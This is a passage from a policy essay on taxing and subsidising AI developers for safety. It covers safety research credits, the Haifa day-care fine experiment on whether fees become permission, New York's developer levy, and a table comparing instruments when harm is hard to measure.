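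### Paying for safety research

The opposite approach is to reduce a developer's tax when it spends on safety. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), which preceded Arbel's work with Eyal-Cohen on the same idea, proposes a tax credit for safety research. It also proposes better tax treatment for testing and alignment (work on making AI systems do what people intend) than for work that only makes models more powerful. Consumers who buy AI products certified as reliable would get a credit too, modelled on incentives for energy-saving goods. Companies with unsafe products would face surcharges and might have to repay earlier tax benefits.

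Officials can calculate the credit from a developer's accounts without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but they have to choose the rate. In the earlier example, $30 million of safeguards prevent $80 million of harm to other people. With no levy or liability, the developer gains nothing from preventing that harm, so it would not buy the safeguards even if a 50 per cent credit reduced their cost to $15 million. If the safeguards also saved the developer $12 million by preventing outages, any credit above 60 per cent would be enough. The right rate depends on how much the developer benefits, which the developer has a reason to understate.

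To catch companies that relabel ordinary work as safety research, Arbel would require detailed records and rely on the American tax authority's experience of checking research claims. That experience would help auditors decide whether a project was research, but it would help less in deciding whether a method for making models follow instructions was safety work or product development, since it may be both. The consumer credit has another weakness, because buyers cannot judge whether a product makes a biological attack more likely, and they gain little themselves if it doesn't.

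A credit is also easier for an industry to accept than a tax. Sproul and Zilberman, citing earlier work, note that industries tend to prefer subsidies to tradable permits and permits to taxes, because subsidies raise their income and taxes reduce it. But a subsidy makes the business more profitable, and if that draws in another developer, total risk may rise even though each company has become a little safer.

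### Does a fee become permission?

Some people object to all such charges because paying may make a company feel entitled to continue. The best-known evidence comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for being more than ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine.

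Late arrivals rose to about twice their earlier level in the six centres, but not in the others. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as something they had bought. Another is that parents had been unsure what the centre would do about lateness, and learned that the worst consequence was a fine of 10 shekels. When the centres removed the fine after the sixteenth week, lateness stayed at the higher level.

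The experiment does not show that charges usually fail. The fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and the study covered only a few centres. In another paper, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini found that students offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse on a test than students offered nothing, but those offered a whole shekel did better than both. Even small charges can work when they don't replace a sense of obligation. Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents on plastic bags in 2002, and shoppers' use of the bags fell by about 90 per cent.

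Unlike a day-care parent who is embarrassed in front of a teacher, an AI developer's directors have to consider profits, so a levy of hundreds of millions of dollars would get their attention whether or not they felt guilty. But some developers also limit risk for other reasons, including their employees' convictions and their own public promises. A small fee could weaken these reasons if managers came to think that paying it took care of safety. The day-care result also suggests that if a government charges for risk and later stops, as Britain did with its pension levy, the earlier restraint may not return.

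The law can limit what a payment permits. Under New York's Act, a large developer can operate its model in the state only if it pays the required share. But the Act's duties add to the developer's other legal obligations and do not replace them. A company that has paid must still report serious incidents within 72 hours and can still be penalised for ignoring its own safety framework. A levy on risk could include the same rule, so that paying it gave no defence in court.

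Faivre and Cen think some harms should not have a price. Their examples are privacy violations and discrimination, where a charge might suggest that a certain amount is acceptable. One could make the same argument about exposing millions of people to a risk of death without their consent. Governments do permit activities that carry such risks, including nuclear power and air travel, but they also set minimum safety standards. If a practice is too dangerous at any price a developer could pay, a ban is clearer than a very large levy.

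### How the instruments cope with poor measurement

The table compares how the instruments cope with unknown expected harm, hidden differences between developers, and measures that developers can improve without becoming safer.

| Instrument | Expected harm is unknown | Developers' differences are hidden | Developers can game the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target with an adjustable charge | Usable, but the target may be badly wrong | Careful and careless developers pay the same rate | Developers meet the target while the danger grows |
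| Limit with tradable permits | Works well if officials know roughly where the danger begins | Permits go to whoever values them most, careful or not | More efficient training weakens a limit on compute |
| Collective charge | Needs an outcome that varies from year to year | Works without tracing harm to anyone | Developers gain by hiding incidents from the public count |
| Refundable bond | Needs the worst loss but not its probability | Developers have to prove that they are safer | Developers aim for whatever evidence releases the money |
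| Testing combined with liability | Works for harm that tests detect or developers can pay for | Testing separates them as far as it is accurate | Fails if dangerous models pass |
| Oversight fee | Unaffected, but gives little direct incentive to be safe | Unaffected, and inspectors may learn more | Developers have little to gain |
| Excess-profit tax | Unaffected, but may not change behaviour | Taxes careful and careless developers alike | Developers move profits to other businesses |
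| Safety credit | Usable, but the right size is uncertain | Rewards spending whether or not it reduces risk | Developers relabel other research as safety work |
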